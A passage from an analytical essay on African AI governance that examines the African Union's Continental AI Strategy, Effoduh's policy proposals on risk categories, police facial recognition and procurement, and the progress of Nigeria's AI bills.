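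The African Union advises states to begin governing AI with their existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer protection, competition and cyber security. This fits Effoduh's 2020 argument that general laws already apply to AI. It then advises states to look for gaps, and the Strategy suggests three: protection for gig workers, standards for buying AI systems with public money, and approval of AI as a medical device. Medical device approval would address the accuracy of diagnostic tools, which is not tested under data protection law.

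Some of the other measures are quite ambitious, including national oversight bodies that can offer redress, public registers of AI systems in use, and model laws for states to adapt. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large AI systems with major effects on African societies. But the Strategy gives nobody the power to stop a group that does not apply. It leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out its proposals, and it has no penalties for those that do nothing.

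The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. A review is due in 2027, and the main projects are to start in 2028.

The first phase is nearly over, and its visible results are mostly meetings and more plans. A five-year implementation plan supports member states, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*. AU-PIDA, the African Union's infrastructure programme, reported a high-level dialogue in 2025 with participants from more than 40 countries. In April 2026 ministers discussed AI governance and security and adopted the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026). The index that would measure each state's readiness for AI was still at the planning stage in May, according to the OECD's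 database entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

Regional blocs have begun to follow with AI strategies of their own. Whitehead (2026) reported in November, in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, that the East African Community has a draft strategy before its ministers. According to APC's *Is gender surviving Africa's AI policy boom?*, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa began consultations on its own strategy in August.

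Governments seem to have followed the Strategy's advice to write national strategies much more readily than its advice on what to regulate. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* summarises an index in which 97 researchers scored each of 54 states on 80 indicators. Every region scored highest on strategy and vision and lowest on implementation, and independent oversight bodies were very rare. None of the national strategies in the index dealt explicitly with the working conditions of data labellers or platform workers, although the African Union had named gig work as a possible gap in the law.

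The 2024 article appeared a month after the Continental AI Strategy and does not discuss it. Effoduh criticises the strategy in the 2026 article on decolonising AI governance, as one of the initiatives that practise "normative mimicry". The strategy's text gives this criticism some support. It names the EU's AI Act, a British initiative and Canada's AI and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025, under "best practices" from abroad. The strategy also recommends risk-based regulation, impact assessments and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), which are all familiar from Europe.

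The Strategy's first principle, however, is "Local First", and states are expected to adapt any model law to their own needs. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (2026), Spiniello objects to accounts that treat countries outside the United States, China and Europe mainly as recipients of other people's rules. Spiniello reads the Strategy, the Malabo Convention and the Data Policy Framework as a way for African states to agree on priorities before international negotiations are settled. Both readings are plausible because the Strategy promises adaptation but leaves nearly all of it to the member states.

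### Regulatory annexation

The 2024 article similarly criticizes foreign models in general. Effoduh and colleagues borrow Vincent Obia's term "regulatory annexation" for the practice of importing foreign rules "without proper context fine-tuning". They argue that rules reflect the values of the places they come from, and that large technology companies operating from abroad do not understand the social and legal conditions in which Africans use their products. African governments should therefore determine which values their rules serve and who benefits from them.

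Yet the same article draws on EU law for its own proposals. It calls the GDPR "instructive" on children's data and, after describing the AI Act's risk categories, says that Africans "must follow suit" in dealing firmly with dangerous uses.

The authors borrow selectively, which answers most of the charge of inconsistency, because they object to copying foreign rules without adapting them, not to foreign ideas themselves. They adapt the risk categories by proposing stricter treatment of some systems, because African countries lack the data to make those systems work well. But they do not adapt the rules on children. Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's consent when an online service relies on consent to use the data of a child under 16, and lets states lower the age to 13. The authors do not discuss how this would work where families share a phone or parents have no identity documents,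 even though they note that Africa's median age is about 18. They also overlook the 1990 African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, which protects children's privacy.

A rule's origin is a poor guide to whether it suits African conditions. Effoduh and colleagues present the Malabo Convention as an African standard, but its rule on automated decisions follows Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive almost word for word. The main difference is that the African version drops the European exceptions. It is hard to tell from the text whether the drafters adapted the rule deliberately or copied it carelessly.

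### Enforcement, trade and the case for EU rules

Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u's point about weak enforcement is a more practical reason for caution. Weak enforcement would be an especially serious problem for a copy of the EU's AI Act, because the Act relies on national authorities to monitor the market and on accredited bodies to check some high-risk systems before sale. A state without such bodies would have nobody to enforce the law's many duties.

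But relying on strategies alone is also risky, because they are not binding. The Continental AI Strategy encourages governments to use AI for welfare payments, tax collection and policing. If they do this before passing legislation, more people will be subject to automated systems with no new means of redress, leaving them worse protected than before. Poor enforcement is therefore a better reason to pass short laws that existing regulators can apply than to pass no law.

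The best case for aligning with the EU begins with trade. Spiniello notes that European law affects companies abroad because access to the EU's market is valuable. An African company that sells an AI system in Europe has to comply with the AI Act whatever its own country requires, and similar rules at home would spare it from building two versions. Compatible data protection law can also make it easier for European firms to send personal data to African contractors, which is why Mauritius is interested in it.

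The other advantage is that courts and regulators have already tested some European provisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Nigeria's section 37 closely resembles the European rule. A Nigerian court would not have to follow the judgment, but it could use the same reasoning against an agency that has an official approve whatever its software recommends. A country that wrote an entirely new rule would have no such case law to draw on.

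These arguments are strong for data protection and for companies that export to Europe. They are weaker for the AI Act, which became law only in 2024, so there has been little time for case law to develop. They also barely apply to the cases that worry Effoduh most, such as facial recognition by the Ugandan state. A police force doesn't sell products in Europe, so it has no commercial reason to follow European rules. Only its own country's law and institutions can restrain it.

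## What Effoduh asks African lawmakers to do

In 2021 Effoduh made seven recommendations for an AI policy in Nigeria, which did not yet have a national AI strategy. In 2024 Effoduh and colleagues reworked them into five proposals for data governance across Africa, often in the same words.

| Subject | Nigeria, 2021 | Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National priorities | Assess the country's needs, strengths and weaknesses, including its lack of data centres | Kept, with a review of existing data laws and regulators |
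| Human rights standards | Align AI policy with UN and African standards | Kept, for data policy |
| Policing, criminal justice, immigration, national security | Limit the use of AI or justify it | Kept, with stricter risk categories |
| Personal data | Pass a comprehensive law and create an ombudsman | Kept |
| Duties of the state and business | Stress constitutional rights and companies' duty to respect human rights | No longer a separate proposal |
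| Buying AI systems | Favour local systems, buy transparently, and assess the human rights impact of every system | Kept without the impact assessment; adds representative data |
| Jobs and skills | Retrain workers and consider incentives for firms that do not fully automate jobs | Reduced to a call for training |

### Impact assessments, jobs and data trusts

The most important omission from the 2024 article is the human rights impact assessment, which Effoduh wanted in 2021 for every AI system "before its adoption into Nigeria". A buyer would have to work out whose rights a system could harm, how badly, and how to prevent it. The article still asks buyers to weigh risks, but it mentions impact assessments only in a quoted statement in which the authors' research consortium encourages others to carry them out.

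The authors give no reason for the change, and Effoduh still seems to support the idea. In *Jake Effoduh on AI and the Global South*, a podcast interview published by Lawfare in October 2024, he argued that ordinary people should contribute to such assessments (Frazier, Effoduh and Patja, 2024). The 2021 version was too broad, since it would have treated a spam filter like a police database. A narrower duty, for systems that affect people's liberty, income or access to public services, would have been worth keeping.

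The advice on jobs also shrank, although Effoduh had recently seen why it mattered. In the interview, Effoduh described advising a Nigerian cement company, whose workers had hurt their backs carrying heavy bags, to introduce breaks, back braces and a daily limit on bags. The company instead bought an AI-enabled loading machine from Germany and dismissed 250 men. Rules on policing, personal data or government purchasing would not have helped them, because the buyer was a private firm and the machine handles cement. Of all Effoduh's recommendations, the 2021 ones on retraining and incentives come closest to the men's situation, and the 2024 article drops the incentives.

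The main new idea in 2024 is the data trust, which the authors suggest governments might "perhaps even introduce". People authorise independent trustees to make decisions about their data for the benefit of a wider group, much as a land trust manages land for a local community. For example, patients at several clinics could place their medical scans in a trust. If a foreign company wanted to train a diagnostic system on the scans, the trustees could refuse or, with more bargaining power than any single patient, demand that the clinics get the system at a low price.

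A trust could therefore offer some protection against "data colonialism", the authors' term for extracting data from Africa with little regard for consent. But they do not explain who would appoint or pay the trustees. A trust also depends on people being able to choose whether to hand over their data, so it would do little about records that the police or a welfare agency collect by law.

### When software points to a suspect

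Suppose a Nigerian police force wants to buy a facial recognition system that compares travellers' faces at bus stations with photographs of wanted people. In both texts, Effoduh proposes restricting how the police use it. He argues that an AI assessment should not by itself be a basis for "reasonable suspicion", because its predictions are only probable.

Effoduh also objects to predictive policing software, which uses past crime data to forecast who will commit crimes or where, and can therefore repeat the ethnic bias of past policing. He argues that systems that flag people for their travel history or religion can undermine the presumption of innocence, and that systems meant to read emotions from faces are prone to bias and misinterpretation.

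The argument from probability is weak by itself, because a witness can also be mistaken and reasonable suspicion has never required certainty. It is much stronger when the police are looking for a few people in a large crowd. Suppose the cameras scan a million travellers, 100 of whom are wanted, and the system recognises 99 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags one innocent traveller in a thousand. It will flag 99 wanted people and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 9 percent of its matches will be correct.

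If the system makes ten times as many false matches because its developer trained it mostly on European faces, the share of correct matches falls to about 1 percent. Effoduh has used public AI tools in China that failed to recognise a Black user.

The legal basis could also be firmer. Effoduh relies on section 36(5) of Nigeria's constitution, which presumes people innocent when they are charged with a crime, but nobody has charged the traveller at the bus station. Section 35 fits the case better because it protects personal liberty and allows an arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence.

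The words "by themselves" leave the same gap as "solely" in data protection law, because an officer could arrest a traveller over a match and add that the traveller looked nervous. To close this gap, a law would have to require independent evidence, such as an identity check, before an arrest. Effoduh would also let governments use AI in these fields if they "justify the choice", but does not say to whom or by what standard. Both texts cite a 2021 call by the UN human rights office for a moratorium on AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as real-time facial recognition in public places. A moratorium would stop the purchase, but neither text clearly adopts it.

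### The "unacceptable" category

The 2024 article goes further by changing the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. The Act bans systems with an "unacceptable" risk, including those that manipulate people, exploit the vulnerable, or infer religious beliefs from biometric data. High-risk systems are legal, but companies and users must meet strict requirements before and after putting them into service. This category includes many systems for policing, border control, education and employment. The Act requires some lower-risk systems to disclose that they are AI and leaves most others unregulated.

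Effoduh and colleagues suggest that African governments may need to treat "high-powered" AI systems for law enforcement, education and employment as unacceptable until there is enough domestic data for the systems to work well. They argue that African countries should be more cautious than Europe because African countries lack robust datasets and rules.

The change would matter most for systems such as software that ranks job applicants, which a European employer can use after meeting the requirements but an African employer could not use at all. It would matter less for the bus station cameras, because the EU already bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for suspects in serious crimes. The African version would presumably remove those exceptions for a time.

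The paper does not say how anyone would know when the domestic data were sufficient. A supplier could collect a million Nigerian photographs, nearly all from Lagos, and still have a system that fails in the north. Testing results would be more useful than counting data. An independent laboratory could measure the system's errors on Nigerians of different regions, ages and skin tones, and the law could set a maximum for each group. The EU's AI Act already requires the data behind high-risk systems to suit the places where people will use those systems, so African lawmakers could adopt part of the paper's idea without a ban.

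Domestic data may not solve the problem in policing. Nigerian arrest records are domestic, but Effoduh expects records of this kind to reproduce old biases. A predictive system trained on them could pass the authors' test and still send officers to the same neighbourhoods as before. Better data can also make surveillance more dangerous, since accurate facial recognition helps a government follow its opponents. The case for banning police systems should therefore rest on what the police do with them. Poor data is a better reason to restrict hiring software, where inaccurate ranking is a large part of the harm.

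A ban is hardest to defend in education. In the interview, Frazier mentioned AI tutors as something the public might well want, and a ban on powerful education systems could keep them from pupils who have few teachers. The EU's high-risk category for education covers systems that decide admissions, assess students or monitor exams, but not ordinarily a tutor that explains fractions. The proposal does not make this distinction, although it would remove much of the objection. The proposal would also need an exception for supervised trials, because a complete ban would make it harder to find out how well a system works in African schools.

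### Buying a solution to a problem

Effoduh advises governments to begin procurement, or government purchasing, by describing a problem and leaving room for different solutions, instead of prescribing one. The police would invite bids for ways to stop thieves robbing travellers at bus stations, rather than ask for 500 facial recognition cameras. One company might offer cameras and another better lighting and emergency call points. The police could try one or both at a single station and revise their plans.

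If the police still chose facial recognition, they would have to define its public benefit and assess its long-term risks. Effoduh also recommends open licensing terms and interoperability, so that the system works with other companies' products. Otherwise the police might have to replace the whole system to change supplier. The seller should also give Nigerian staff the knowledge to run and repair the system.

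This is probably the most practical of the three proposals, because a government can write such terms into a contract without waiting for a new law. The difficulty is checking that the supplier keeps to them. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* argues for contracts that let the government inspect AI systems, but warns that contracts cannot replace public employees who know how to test them. Nigerian public institutions already need clearance for IT projects from NITDA, the government's technology agency, so NITDA could make Effoduh's terms a condition of clearance.

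Effoduh also wants governments to favour local systems, especially for public purposes. According to the 2021 brief, Nigeria imports more than 90 percent of its software, so it is understandable to want to keep money and skills at home. But fewer bidders usually mean higher prices, and some sellers of proprietary software would refuse open licences. A local company might also be reselling a foreign system. Effoduh sets no limit on how much extra a government should pay or how much accuracy it should give up. If a hospital bought a worse diagnostic system because it was Nigerian, its patients would get worse care for the sake of local industry.

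### Giving affected people a say

In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Effoduh argued that the state should not make the rules alone. It needs the power to stop companies and award damages, but the people affected should help decide where to use AI and how to design it. Effoduh supports an approach between "top-down" and "bottom-up", probably "middle-out", which appears as "needle-out" in the automatic transcript. Some people may want AI in farming and finance but not in their private lives. Effoduh also thinks air passengers should be able to refuse facial recognition, and the same argument would apply at a bus station.

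Effoduh's main example is a North American company that launched a financial app in Chad, partly to help people save for retirement. The app failed. Effoduh told the company it should have learned that life expectancy in Chad is below 65 and that people needed their money for food and school.

The company should have asked its customers what they wanted, but life expectancy is poor evidence here. The figure is low partly because many children die, and Chadians who survive childhood have a much better chance of reaching old age. Effoduh's point about immediate needs is more convincing. The story is also Effoduh's account of an unnamed company, so it illustrates the argument more than it proves it.

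Effoduh would also give people a right to contest bias. That right could go further than section 37 of Nigeria's data protection law if it let a rejected borrower see the lender's results for different groups. Even the existing right under section 37 is weak in practice. In its 2024 annual report, as quoted by African Arguments, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission calls the disregard for real human involvement in decisions "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission also suspects that many people have lost benefits without learning the real reason.

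Effoduh admits that consulting people at the grassroots is difficult and expensive, but does not address the possibility that a majority might want something harmful. Travellers who fear robbery could well vote for the cameras, even if most of the people falsely matched belonged to a minority. Effoduh mentions AI tools that supposedly detect sexual orientation and the danger they would pose in Uganda. Local support would not make such a tool acceptable, so public participation has to be limited by rights that a majority cannot remove.

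### Money, staff and lighter rules

Effoduh and colleagues concede that many African states lack the money and staff to establish data governance programmes, and that their regulators lack the tools to keep up. They also mention unequal access to electricity and the internet, companies whose data are scattered across departments, and the quality of democratic institutions. They recommend that governments set aside more resources, invest in regulators and build infrastructure. This is sensible advice, but they don't explain what a government with few inspectors should do first.

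Politicians have used similar concerns to argue for caution. The Kenyan Senate committee whose advice Whitehead reported wants AI legislation to wait for a national policy, but it could still favour strict rules later. Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Nigerian Senate's committee on ICT and cybersecurity, comes closer to a case for light rules. In THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), Salisu said Nigeria's main digital bill was meant to be "an enabling framework", with different requirements for different kinds of AI and room for later revision. A small company can comply with a few clear duties, and a small regulator can check them. Lawmakers can also add to a short law once they know where harm occurs.

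This is a good argument for regulating start-ups lightly, but a poor one for leaving the state's own use of AI unregulated. In May 2026 the Nigerian government launched GovGuide, an assistant that helps people find public services in four languages. NITDA also plans AI that drafts regulations and coordinates work between departments. A short list of banned state uses would also be easier to enforce than detailed conditions, because a regulator would only have to show that an agency was using a banned system, without auditing how well it worked. Effoduh and colleagues do not mention this advantage of the "unacceptable" category.

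### Nigeria's strategy and bills

Nigeria now has the national plan that Effoduh was expecting in 2021. Adaramola writes in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* that this strategy, published in 2024, proposes national AI principles, a regulatory body, guidelines for responsible AI and a framework for managing risk. These proposals are similar in spirit to Effoduh's brief, but they are not binding. In *The Status of AI Regulation in Nigeria*, Ebrusike and Anyasi welcomed the strategy's ethical framework and called for detailed plans to carry it out.

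Nigerian lawyers seem to share some of Effoduh's concerns. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, collected answers from 27 lawyers in 2024 and held a discussion with seven more. The participants had limited confidence in Nigeria's institutions and preferred locally adapted rules to copies of foreign ones. But the sample was small, and the 27 were volunteers from a WhatsApp group of about 400.

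Legislators have introduced several AI bills since 2021. The first, which would have created an agency to regulate AI and robotics research, did not pass. Two more followed in 2023 and another in 2024. In December 2024, the National Assembly combined the pending bills for a second reading. A 2025 bill would create a National AI Commission.

The most advanced is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which mostly covers electronic transactions and digital public services but also has rules on AI. As Adaramola describes it, AI systems would have to be fair, transparent, secure, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight. NITDA could order audits, suspend systems that pose an imminent risk, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2 percent of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria. The bill would also set up a regulatory sandbox, which could host the supervised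 trials that Effoduh's proposal needs.

Adaramola found no fixed risk categories in the bill. NITDA would write rules later, considering a system's purpose, the likelihood and severity of harm, whether people could reverse its effects, and how independently it operates. But Salisu said in July that the bill sorts AI into "about four or five" categories. Legislators amended the bill in 2026, which may explain the difference.

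The bill would improve oversight of the bus station cameras, because it would require human oversight by the police and allow NITDA to examine the system. But according to Adaramola, it has no equivalent of Effoduh's temporary ban. It would also give the main role to a government agency that both promotes and regulates AI, and a penalty of 2 percent of revenue would do little to deter a police force, which has no sales revenue.

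A separate 2025 bill on digital sovereignty takes the concern about foreign control much further than Effoduh does. Foreign companies that train AI on Nigerian data would have to pay 2 percent of their Nigerian revenue into an AI development fund. AI companies would have to do at least 30 percent of their research on such data in Nigeria, and foreign digital companies would have to store Nigerian users' data there. These requirements could pay for some of the local systems Effoduh wants, but they could also raise costs and give the Nigerian state easy access to more personal data, which Effoduh has reason to fear.

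Human oversight and risk-based rules are common worldwide, so the similarities between these plans and Effoduh's advice are not evidence that he influenced the plans. A flattering profile in BusinessDay reports that he recommended urgent changes to Nigeria's data protection laws after a 2024 data breach, but it does not report that the government adopted them.

Nigeria's main bill has also missed several deadlines. It passed its second reading in the Senate in July 2025, according to Radio Nigeria Kaduna (2025). That November, the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) announced that the bill would go to the president within the week. According to Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law*, the National Assembly was expected to consider it by the end of March 2026. In July 2026, Salisu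 said it was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. It does not appear to have passed by early December.
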